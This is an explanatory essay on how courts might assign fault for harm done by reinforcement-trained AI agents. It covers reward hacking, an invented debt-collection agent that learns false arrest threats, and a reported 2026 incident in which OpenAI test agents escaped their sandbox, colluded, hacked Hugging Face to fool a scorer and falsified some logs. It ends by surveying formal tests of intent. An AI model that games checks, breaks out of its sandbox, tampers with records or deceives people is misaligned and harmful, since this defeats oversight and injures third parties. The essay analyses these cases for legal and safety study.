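# Responsibility for harm done by AI agents trained with rewards

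## How reward training works and what the law asks about fault

An AI agent is a system, today usually a large language model connected to tools, that pursues a goal over many steps, such as running code, searching the web, sending messages and spending money. Developers train many agents with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores what the agent has done and an algorithm makes highly scored behaviour more likely. This training can strengthen behaviour that nobody wanted, as long as it scores well. When an agent trained this way harms someone, a court has to apply ideas of intention, awareness and care that judges and legislators developed for human beings, and it is not obvious whose intention or care the court should consider.

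An agent usually involves three parties. The developer is the company that trains the model and chooses what to reward. The deployer, called the "operator" in some laws and bills, is the company or person that puts the agent to work, such as a bank that has it answer customers. The user gives the agent a particular task. A single company can be all three, but often the people who chose the reward have never met the people who use the agent or the people it harms.

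### From a score to a habit

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains the basic loop with a thermostat. The thermostat has to keep a room at 70°F and starts with no rule for doing so. At each moment it turns the heater on or off, and it earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds the algorithm makes the choices that led to points more likely, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The points are the reward signal. The rule that links situations to actions is the policy, which the algorithm learned from scoring that a person wrote.

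A language model doesn't start from nothing. It has already learned from a vast amount of text, so it arrives with a large repertoire of behaviours, good and bad. The trainer gives it a task, the model produces several attempts, and a grader scores each one. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that well-scored attempts become more probable and badly scored ones less. Then the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times over the same tasks. Because a model can drift a long way in pursuit of points, trainers often add a penalty for moving too far from where it began, so that the algorithm is looking for the policy with the largest value of

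average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β is a number the developer picks. A large β keeps the model close to its old behaviour; a small one gives the algorithm more freedom to chase the score. Many developers of reasoning models, Lambert notes, have dropped the penalty altogether.

Two features of this procedure matter for fault. First, an agent typically acts many times before it gets a score, and that single score applies to the whole run. In a simple set-up, a good score therefore reinforces every step, including steps that contributed nothing and steps that someone would have forbidden if asked. Second, training depends on variation between attempts. If a model always succeeds at a task, or never does, every attempt gets the same score and the model doesn't change, so many developers train only on problems that the model already solves between 20% and 80% of the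 time. A bad habit that training has strengthened will therefore usually have appeared earlier, at a lower rate, in the developer's own training runs.

### Graders, and what they miss

Developers use three main kinds of grader. The oldest for language models is human opinion. People compare two answers and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual statistical form, in which the reward model gives each answer a number and the gap between two numbers predicts how often people will prefer one answer to the other. Equal numbers predict an even split, and a lead of two points predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. The training algorithm then uses those numbers as the score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for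 Claude Opus 5 reports that the company engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection", among other things.

Developers don't need opinions to score work that a program can check, such as a maths answer with a known solution or code with tests to pass. For other work, they increasingly use models as graders, which follow a written list of criteria called a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the standard formula, which is a weighted sum. The grading model scores the answer on each criterion, multiplies each score by that criterion's weight, and adds up the results. Lambert puts the cost of one human comparison at a dollar or more, and that of a model's judgement at less than a cent. He warns that human ratings are noisy but not very biased, while a model's ratings are consistent but may be consistently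 wrong.

Each of these graders measures a proxy, something that stands in for what people actually want. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, use the example of a video app. Its designers want people to enjoy the videos, but enjoyment is hard to measure and watch-time is easy, so they reward watch-time. The system then learns to keep people watching, whether or not they enjoy the videos. A reliable checker doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to decide what to reward and by how much. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats that choice as one of the central difficulties of the method.

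Early in training, the reward score and the real quality of the model's answers tend to rise together. Later, the score can keep rising while the quality levels off and then falls, a pattern known as over-optimisation. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, human raters like supportive answers, and a model that has learned this too well will flatter users. In April 2025, after an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model warmly encouraged a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet.

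Automatic checks can fail when an agent finds a way to score highly that the people who set the task did not want, which is called reward hacking. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reproduces reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. In one passage, a model plans to make a verification function return "true" for any input. In another, a model plans to report success immediately when the input is empty. OpenAI calls reward hacking "a common problem in training and evaluations" in a technical report of August 2026.

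Even a high score earned honestly does not show what an agent has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. As long as the coin stayed there, the agent's score could not show whether its goal was to get the coin or to run right. Any formal test of intent has to overcome this problem.

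### Crime, tort and the four levels of fault

A harmful act can lead to a criminal case, a tort case, or both. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes to punish and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person sues, usually for money, and that person generally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Most serious crimes also require a particular mental state, called mens rea, whereas a careless defendant often has to pay in tort even when no prosecutor would bring charges.

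The *Model Penal Code* gives the tidiest account of criminal mental states. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published it in 1962, and it isn't itself law anywhere. As Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains, its drafters wanted legislatures to replace words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five American states whose provisions on fault were influenced by the Code.

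Purpose, also called direct intent, is the most serious of the four. A person causes a result purposely when causing it is his "conscious object". A man who burns down a rival's shop to ruin him acts purposely, even if he wants the ruin only as a step towards buying the land cheaply.

The next kind of fault is knowledge, which means that the person is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause the result, though he does not aim at it. In the textbook example, a man puts a bomb on a cargo plane to collect the insurance on the freight. He has no wish to kill the pilot, but he knows the pilot will die. Some legal systems also count this as intent and call it oblique intent. The Code does not, because it defines "intentionally" as "purposely". The Code also has a rule for people who avoid finding out. Where an offence requires knowledge that a fact exists, awareness of a high probability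 that it exists is enough, unless the person actually believes that it does not.

Recklessness differs from negligence in whether the person was aware of the risk, even though the conduct may be identical. A driver is reckless if his mechanic has told him that his brakes are failing and he drives into a crowded town anyway. He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and in doing so departs grossly from what a law-abiding person would do. A second driver with the same brakes on the same road is negligent if he was unaware of the risk but should have noticed it, because the brakes had been grinding for weeks and anyone paying attention would have heard them.

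Proof of a higher level of fault also satisfies a lower one, so a prosecutor who must prove recklessness can do so by proving purpose. If a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. Negligence is enough for criminal liability only where the legislature has said so.

Purpose, knowledge and recklessness are subjective tests because they depend on what was in the defendant's mind, although a jury uses an outside standard to decide whether a risk was unjustifiable. Nobody can inspect a mind directly. *The Phantom Agent*, a law article by Gervais and Nay about AI and intent, cites *Morissette v. United States*, a Supreme Court case on the theft of government property. The Court insisted on criminal intent as a basic principle and accepted that juries ordinarily infer it from the circumstances. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds of their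 own, and the Code's definition of "person" includes them. A developer can therefore be a defendant even if it is a company, but the agent can't be one because it has no legal personality.

### Reasonable care, strict liability and causation

Negligence is an objective test that compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done. An ordinary lapse is enough in tort, while criminal negligence under the Code requires a gross one. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) explains that courts ask whether a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have taken a precaution that the defendant neglected, and whether that precaution would have prevented the harm. The reasonable person is not the average person, since average people sometimes text while driving. How much precaution is enough may depend on weighing its burden against the harm it would avert.

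The classic negligence case is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, from 1837. Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land. His neighbour warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire, and he replied that he would chance it. The haystack caught fire, and the neighbour's cottages burned. Menlove's lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgement, even if it was poor, but the court held him to the standard of an ordinarily prudent man. A modern prosecutor might well call him reckless because he had heard the warnings, but the civil court did not need to find recklessness to hold him liable.

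Strict liability applies regardless of fault. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable for injuries it causes, however secure the cage was. In criminal law, the Code calls this absolute liability and confines it to minor violations and to offences under other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it. Strict liability applies much more widely in tort, most importantly to manufacturers of defective products. Software has traditionally been an exception. Gervais and Nay explain that American courts treated it as information or a service, so an injured person had to prove negligence and tie it to a specific human error. In recent cases, courts have begun to analyse AI systems as designed products, which makes the exception look less secure.

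Whatever the level of fault, the defendant's conduct must also have caused the harm. Courts usually start with the "but-for" test, under which conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The developer, the deployer and the user can all meet this test, because a given harm might never have occurred without the developer's training, the deployer's decision to use the agent and the user's instruction. Courts therefore also consider whether the harm was a foreseeable result of what each party did. Generally, the kind of harm must be foreseeable but the exact way it came about need not be, so a harm can count as foreseeable even if the agent caused it by a method it developed unexpectedly during training.

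### An invented case: the debt-collection agent

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer trains an agent to collect consumer debts by chat. The agent practises on debtors played by another model, and the developer rewards it only for money recovered, with no penalty for lies. Failing to pay an ordinary consumer debt is not a crime, but the agent falsely threatens debtors with arrest in 2% of its conversations when training starts and in 11% by the end.

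A debt-collection agent can learn to threaten debtors without anyone telling it to. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the same practice debtor and recovers $0, $0, $100 and $300, an average of $100. One common type of algorithm compares each attempt with that average. It makes what the agent wrote in the two failed conversations less likely, leaves the likelihood of the third roughly unchanged, and makes the fourth more likely. If the fourth contained a threat of arrest, the threat becomes more likely along with the polite greeting and the payment plan. If threats tend to bring in more money, the agent will make them more often after thousands of such comparisons.

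A collection company then deploys the agent on 100,000 real debtors, one conversation each. The company's clerks are the users, and they hand over the accounts. The rate stays at 11%, so the agent threatens 11,000 people. The harm averages $500 per person, such as rent money handed over in a panic or a day's wages lost looking for a lawyer, and totals $5.5 million. If the rate had stayed at 2%, the agent would have threatened 2,000 people and done $1 million of harm.

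The reward therefore accounts for 9,000 of the threats and $4.5 million of the damage, but no individual debtor can prove that the threat they received was one of the 9,000. Each can show a probability of nine in eleven, or about 82%, that the threat would not have come without that training. If a court accepts statistics of this kind as proof, 82% is well above the "more likely than not" standard.

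The developer's logs show the climb from 2% to 11%, but the collection company has seen only the recovery figures. An engineer who read the logs and released the agent anyway is much like the driver whose mechanic had warned him, while one who never opened them is more like the driver who didn't notice the grinding.

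## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and what training had rewarded

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, trying to pass the test. OpenAI had trained the agents, deployed them and set their tasks, so it was the developer, deployer and user. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone outside the company.

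The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a specified weakness and asks it to build a working attack. A successful attack reveals a secret string, the flag, which the agent submits. Two models took part in the intrusion: GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later reconstructed the events from the agents' transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They attribute about 95% of the agents involved to the research model. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

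### What the training runs had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that it had rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original code, only by sending inputs to a hidden copy and comparing the results. The agent found a way to reach the hidden copy and submitted the original as its own work. It received a positive reward, and the algorithm reinforced this behavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published alongside the technical report, quotes the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts: "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine."

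In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site had no option for setting the time. The agent explored the machine it was running on, gave itself full control of it, and used that control to change the time. It again earned a positive reward.

Cheating became more common over the training runs that led up to the incident. In one run that fed into the research model, attempts to probe systems outside the task also became more common. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but more serious ones, such as those that shared data, "rose sharply". OpenAI trains its models to work in teams through an official tool, and it believes the habit of working together spread to settings where the tool was switched off.

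OpenAI concludes that reinforcing out-of-bounds behaviour "may have contributed" to what the research model did in July, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. A rise in such behaviour during training would be expected if the rewards taught it, but the rise can't show how the model would have behaved without those rewards.

Broken training tasks probably made the problem worse. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents without internet access, and it tried to break out to get the documents. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. It tries to repair such tasks, but says it can't catch them all at its scale of training. When a task has no legitimate solution, an agent can earn full marks only by breaking the rules, so rule-breaking is the only behaviour that training can reinforce.

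Cheating is also hard to distinguish from a clever solution. Most of the cheating OpenAI sees consists of looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of code, and a customer would sometimes want a shortcut. Since the incident, the company has been making wider use of graders that look at how an agent did a task and reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

### Impossible questions and missing safeguards

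ExploitGym had the same flaw as the spreadsheet task, on a much larger scale. For 198 of its 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board, and OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers get.

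OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking requests. It also left out the products' standing instructions that tell coding agents to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that adding its product instructions and surrounding software could cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. A filter that blocks hacking would have defeated the purpose of the test, but it's less obvious that the test required leaving out an instruction to stay within bounds.

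OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' chains of thought. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it expanded that monitoring after the incident, so the monitors it had in July might not have done as well.

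### What OpenAI knew, and when

| Date (2026) | What happened | When OpenAI learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. | At the time: an internal team saw signs of both. |
| 27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym scan OpenAI's internal network. | At the time: responders trace the scan to the test and find the message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
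| 5 July | Responders discover that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service. | At the time: OpenAI shuts the service down and fixes the weaknesses it has found. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. | At the time: OpenAI approved the restart. |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board. | Looking back, after 19 July. |
| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's systems. | Looking back, from 20 July. |
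| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by unidentified AI agents. OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its data is affected. | At the time, but OpenAI doesn't yet know that the agents are its own. |
| 19–20 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own network and set off an alert. | During the event: staff begin stopping the runs, find the link to Hugging Face and tell the company. |
| By 26 August | OpenAI reviews its training records. | Looking back: the rewarded copying, and the rise in probing and in serious unauthorised messages. |

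OpenAI disclosed the breach to the public on 21 July. The company had been unaware of it for about a week. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) attributes this delay to inadequate monitoring.

The entry for 27 June seems the most important for judging fault. Two weeks before the breach, responders had worked out that the network scan, the test and the message board were connected. Yet when a worse compromise came to light eight days later, the leaders handling it didn't know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. What staff had seen by then was also less serious than what followed, since those attacks were on OpenAI's own systems. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated run had used exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to create a repository on the site, but OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected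 to the July intrusion.

OpenAI's two August accounts describe the early warnings differently. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter account says they "should have". The second wording comes closer to admitting a lapse, but both rely on hindsight and neither says who ought to have acted.

### Where the independent review differs

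In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been looking for the test's solutions in Hugging Face's database. The technical report likewise describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. However, they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the flag.

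The reviewers had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. The reviewers had no time to check these labels closely, and they warn that the two motives often overlap. In its shorter account, OpenAI accepts that most of the agents already had the flag, which is closer to the reviewers' position on this point than to that of its own technical report.

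OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the one it already had, and the attack didn't raise any agent's score. The actual scoring rule therefore can't explain the intrusion on its own. The agents acted on a mistaken belief about what would earn a pass, and whatever habits they had learned in training also influenced what they did.

The two investigations also differ over tampering with records. OpenAI says it observed attempts to falsify records of actions, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they received, or about 7%. All of these were small tests, and the reviewers can't rule out subtler changes they missed. Both investigations found that the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and found little sign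 that they were trying to deceive people. Still, anyone who wants to use such logs as evidence in court will have to address the fact that agents altered some of them.

The agents' instructions told them to use only the specified weakness and warned that other methods would fail. In the transcript samples they checked, the reviewers found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task, and many that wrote that it was not. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent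 tried to do so.

The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and let the company redact confidential information. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts, and they caught it making errors. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI is the only source for the findings about rewarded cheating. Those findings embarrass OpenAI, which is some reason to believe them, but an outsider can't tell how common the rewarded cheating was or whether the published examples are typical.

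### The damage

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had identified the agents. It reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and found no tampering with its public models and datasets. In a later account, quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier, it said the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test or a related one. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that this figure covers only customer content. The agents also reached an internal database, production systems and source code, and they were active inside the company for about two and a half days.

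OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens. Most of the known harm was therefore lost confidentiality and cleanup work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

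### Anthropic's incidents and the proceedings so far

Other developers' agents have done similar things. METR had already recorded 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies escaped from a test environment, fabricated results or did something their users did not want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed incidents from the summer of 2026 in which a recent model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations.

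Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. In August, Schneier asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute. He compared the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped its creator's control.

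The European Commission's AI Office, which has had powers to enforce the EU's AI Act since August, sent requests for information to both OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concern security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, and that some argue an exemption for research covers such tests.

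Faisal reported in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) that formal cases could open in December 2026, though the decision may slip into January. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

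## How to test whether an agent intended a result

Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have wanted to pass a test, so intuitively they intended the break-in but not the cleanup that followed. Several researchers have tried to turn that intuition into a test of intent that doesn't assume a human mind, though such a test wouldn't settle whether a court should use it.

### Direct intent, means and side effects

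The legal philosopher R. A. Duff divides intention into three parts, which *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) applies to AI. A person intends a result if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Duff also offers a test of failure, under which a person intends those effects whose absence would make her action a failure in her own eyes. If the debt-collection agent threatens a debtor with arrest, the threat fails if the debtor pays nothing, but not if the debtor pays without falling ill from the stress. The test therefore suggests that the agent intended the payment but not the illness.

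*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) restates the legal concepts of intent in terms that don't require a human brain. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, estimates, even if wrongly, that its action can cause the result, and aims at it. The agent doesn't have to think the result is likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to kill, since otherwise people could go unpunished for attempts they expected to fail.

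An agent also directly intends the necessary steps towards its goal, whether or not it welcomes them. In an English case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was his means of exposing corruption.

For oblique intent, Ashton modifies the textbook case of the plane bomber so that the bomb often fails to explode. The deaths are then far from certain when he plants it, but almost certain if his plan succeeds. Ashton considers this enough for intent, because otherwise a bomber could escape a finding of intent by using an unreliable bomb.

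These definitions are weak in how they define aim. For Ashton, an agent aims at a result if it explicitly wants it, or if another available action was foreseeably less likely to cause it. Read literally, the second condition is far too broad. An honest message is less likely than a threat to make a debtor ill, so any agent that sent the threat and could foresee the illness would directly intend it. The definitions would then no longer distinguish a purpose from a side effect.

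### Asking what the agent would otherwise have done

A better way to identify an aim is to ask what the agent would have done if the world had been slightly different. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had its action made no difference to that outcome. The model consists of variables, equations for how they affect one another, and a utility, which is a number for how good each possible world is for the agent. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility (EU). If it chose action a over an alternative a′, it intended to affect outcome O when

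EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed at the value that a would have given it)

If the alternative would be at least as good as a once the outcome was guaranteed either way, then the outcome was the agent's reason for choosing a.

An agent can have two reasons for an action, either of which would have been enough. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, because he wants both of them dead. If either were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so testing each death separately would wrongly suggest that he intended neither. They therefore look for a set of outcomes that would leave the agent no reason to act if all of them were going to happen anyway, and from which none can be dropped. Here that set contains both deaths, so Louis intended both. If he had cared only about Rufus, the set would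 not include Sibella's death.

The formula identifies what an agent wanted to affect, but not in which direction. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation wants to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, she didn't intend the death. The 2018 paper deals with this by adding that an agent intends only the best outcome it thought possible. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a video recommender gains from watch-time and shows people addictive videos. Now and then a user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible outcome for the system. Under the 2018 definition, that is the only outcome the system intends, even though it can't make anyone fall asleep.

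Ward and colleagues instead fix the outcome that the agent's behaviour actually produces, and only in the circumstances where it produces it. If π is the policy the agent follows, π̂ is an alternative policy and Y is a set of outcomes, the agent intends Y when

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y fixed as π would have caused it)

Again, neither Y nor the circumstances can include anything unnecessary, so an agent can't intend something it believes it has no power to influence.

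Both formulas require the agent's utilities and beliefs, which an outsider rarely knows. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an investigator guarantees the outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses best under any such change to the environment, and abandons an alternative only when it gains by doing so. Real agents meet these conditions only roughly.

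### The threat and the illness

Suppose the debt-collection agent expects to recover $130 from a debtor by threatening her with arrest, or $100 by sending an honest message. To apply the tests, we need to know where the $130 comes from. Suppose $40 of it comes from her fear. The rest of the threatening message would bring in $90 by itself, less than the honest message because it has less room for a payment plan.

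| Situation | Threat recovers | Honest message recovers | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | $130 | $100 | Threatens |
| Fear has no effect on payment | $90 | $100 | Sends the honest message |
| The debtor is afraid whichever message she gets | $130 | $140 | Sends the honest message |
| The debtor pays $130 whichever message she gets | $130 | $130 | Has no reason to threaten |
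| The debtor falls ill whichever message she gets | $130 | $100 | Threatens |

The agent threatens debtors because fear makes them pay. If fear stops working, or the debtor is already afraid, the agent switches to honesty. It therefore directly intends both the payment, as its end, and the fear, as its means, much as the man in the English case intended the bribe.

The illness, by contrast, is a side effect. Making it certain under both messages changes neither figure, and the agent still threatens the debtor. Preventing it would change nothing either. The agent therefore obliquely intends the illness only if it regards the illness as virtually certain. If one threatened debtor in fifty falls ill, the agent at most foresees a risk. Wages that a debtor loses while looking for a lawyer are also a side effect. Rent money that she hands over in a panic is harder to classify, because it is the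 payment the agent was after.

These results depend on which alternatives we compare. Suppose a defence lawyer compares the threat with leaving the debtor alone, which recovers nothing. A debtor who is afraid but gets no message pays $40, far less than $130, so fear by itself no longer explains the choice. The payment by itself does explain it, and in a model with only these variables, the fear is unnecessary to the explanation.

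Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which a man can save two people and ruin his new shoes, save one person and keep them clean, or do nothing. He saves one. If his choice is compared only with doing nothing, he intended just to save a life. Adding the option of saving two people shows that he also intended to keep his shoes clean. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the comparison may need to include what society regards as the moral choice. In the debt collector's case, that choice is the honest message, and including it makes the fear count as a means again.

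The result also depends on how the model's variables are chosen. In a well-known puzzle, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. Whoever diverts the trolley counts as intending the man's death if the model uses a single variable for the hit and the death, but as intending only the hit if it uses separate ones. Similarly, someone who modelled the debtor's fear and her illness as a single variable, "distress", would conclude that the agent intended the illness. The lawyers would have to argue about which model is right, because the calculation can't be used to decide that.

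Neither test is meant to find oblique intent. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) applies two tests of this kind to the plane bomber and finds that he didn't directly intend the deaths, because he would have planted the same bomb on an empty plane. Ashton then extends both accounts with a definition of oblique intent, which an investigator would need in the illness case.

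### Whether the reward shows what the agent wants

The calculation assumed that the agent wants money, because its developer rewarded it for money. Ashton and Franklin defend this assumption by arguing that if a developer directly rewards an agent for one outcome over others, it is plausible to say that the agent desires that outcome. This approach would appeal to a court because the developer can hand over the reward function, whereas a human defendant's desires are hidden. Ashton and Franklin add that an agent is more likely to do harm while pursuing a legitimate goal than because someone rewarded the harm itself, so an investigator would still have to determine whether the harm was a means to that goal or a side effect.

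An objection associated with the AI researcher Alex Turner is that this confuses what shaped the agent with what the agent wants. The algorithm uses the score to adjust the agent, but the agent doesn't need to have any idea of the score, let alone care about it, for this to work. A child whose parents praise her for tidying up may come to like tidy rooms and never think about the praise. Similarly, the debt collector keeps threatening people after the collection company has put it to work, even if nobody is scoring it any more.

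Training can also produce a goal that matches the reward during training but not in other situations, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The standard example is a game-playing agent that earned its reward for collecting a coin and learned to run right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural test and conclude that getting the coin was not, by itself, the agent's reason for running right, because securing the coin didn't change what it did. Other agents earned their reward for the same thing but trained on levels with the coin in many different places. They went for the coin wherever it was, and when it was right in front of them they no longer headed for the end of the level, so they did intend to get it.

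The debt collector could also have misgeneralised, perhaps by learning to threaten anyone who hesitates. If hesitant debtors in training usually paid more after a threat, its record would look the same as if it wanted money. An investigator could test this by giving it a hesitant debtor whose payment is already on its way. An agent that wants money has nothing to gain from a threat, but one that has learned to threaten hesitant people will make one anyway. The second agent isn't using fear as a means to get money, although the debtor is just as frightened.

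The reward is only a reasonable first guess about what an agent wants. At Hugging Face it would have been a poor guess, because the attack didn't raise any agent's score. Many of the agents were wrong about what the scorer would check, but intent depends on what the agent believes, even if the belief is mistaken. To test whether such an agent attacked in order to pass, an investigator could convince it that it had already passed and see whether it still attacked.

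### Agents that do not predict anything

Duff's definition requires a belief about results, and some agents seem to have none. A model-free agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, then looks that action up when the situation arises. It has no representation of how the world will respond, so it cannot predict what its action will lead to.

Ashton and Franklin compare such agents with people acting out of habit. A driver brakes intentionally at a red light, even though she doesn't stop to predict a collision. They suggest that experience can take the place of belief. If threats brought in more money than honesty during training, the agent acts on a policy that reflects that fact. They admit that this may be "stretching belief too far", and offer disappointment as another possible test. Many of these agents have a value function, which estimates how much reward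 is still to come. If the estimate falls when a debtor stays calm, the agent has registered something like a failure, which is close to Duff's test.

Ashton and Franklin conclude that intent makes sense for a model-free agent only in combination with the environment in which it trained. In practice, a court would need the training data. This seems right, but it takes intent a long way from its ordinary meaning. A driver can usually explain afterwards why she braked, whereas Ashton and Franklin accept that a model-free agent can't explain its own actions.

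Agents built on language models are a mixed case. They are also often trained by trial and error, but the underlying model has already learned from a great deal of text about debts, arrests and frightened people, and it can write out predictions of what will happen. Ward and colleagues cite a theoretical result that any agent able to adapt almost optimally to many changes must have learned a roughly correct model of cause and effect. They argue that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 came close enough for their test to apply.

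One of their examples shows how hard it is to establish what such a model believes. They asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because its behaviour changed once he already had the knowledge. Perhaps GPT-4 hadn't connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it lacked the belief that intent requires. Or perhaps it had understood all along, and the mention of C-4 led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. If so, the teaching may have been intentional.

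### Varying the conditions

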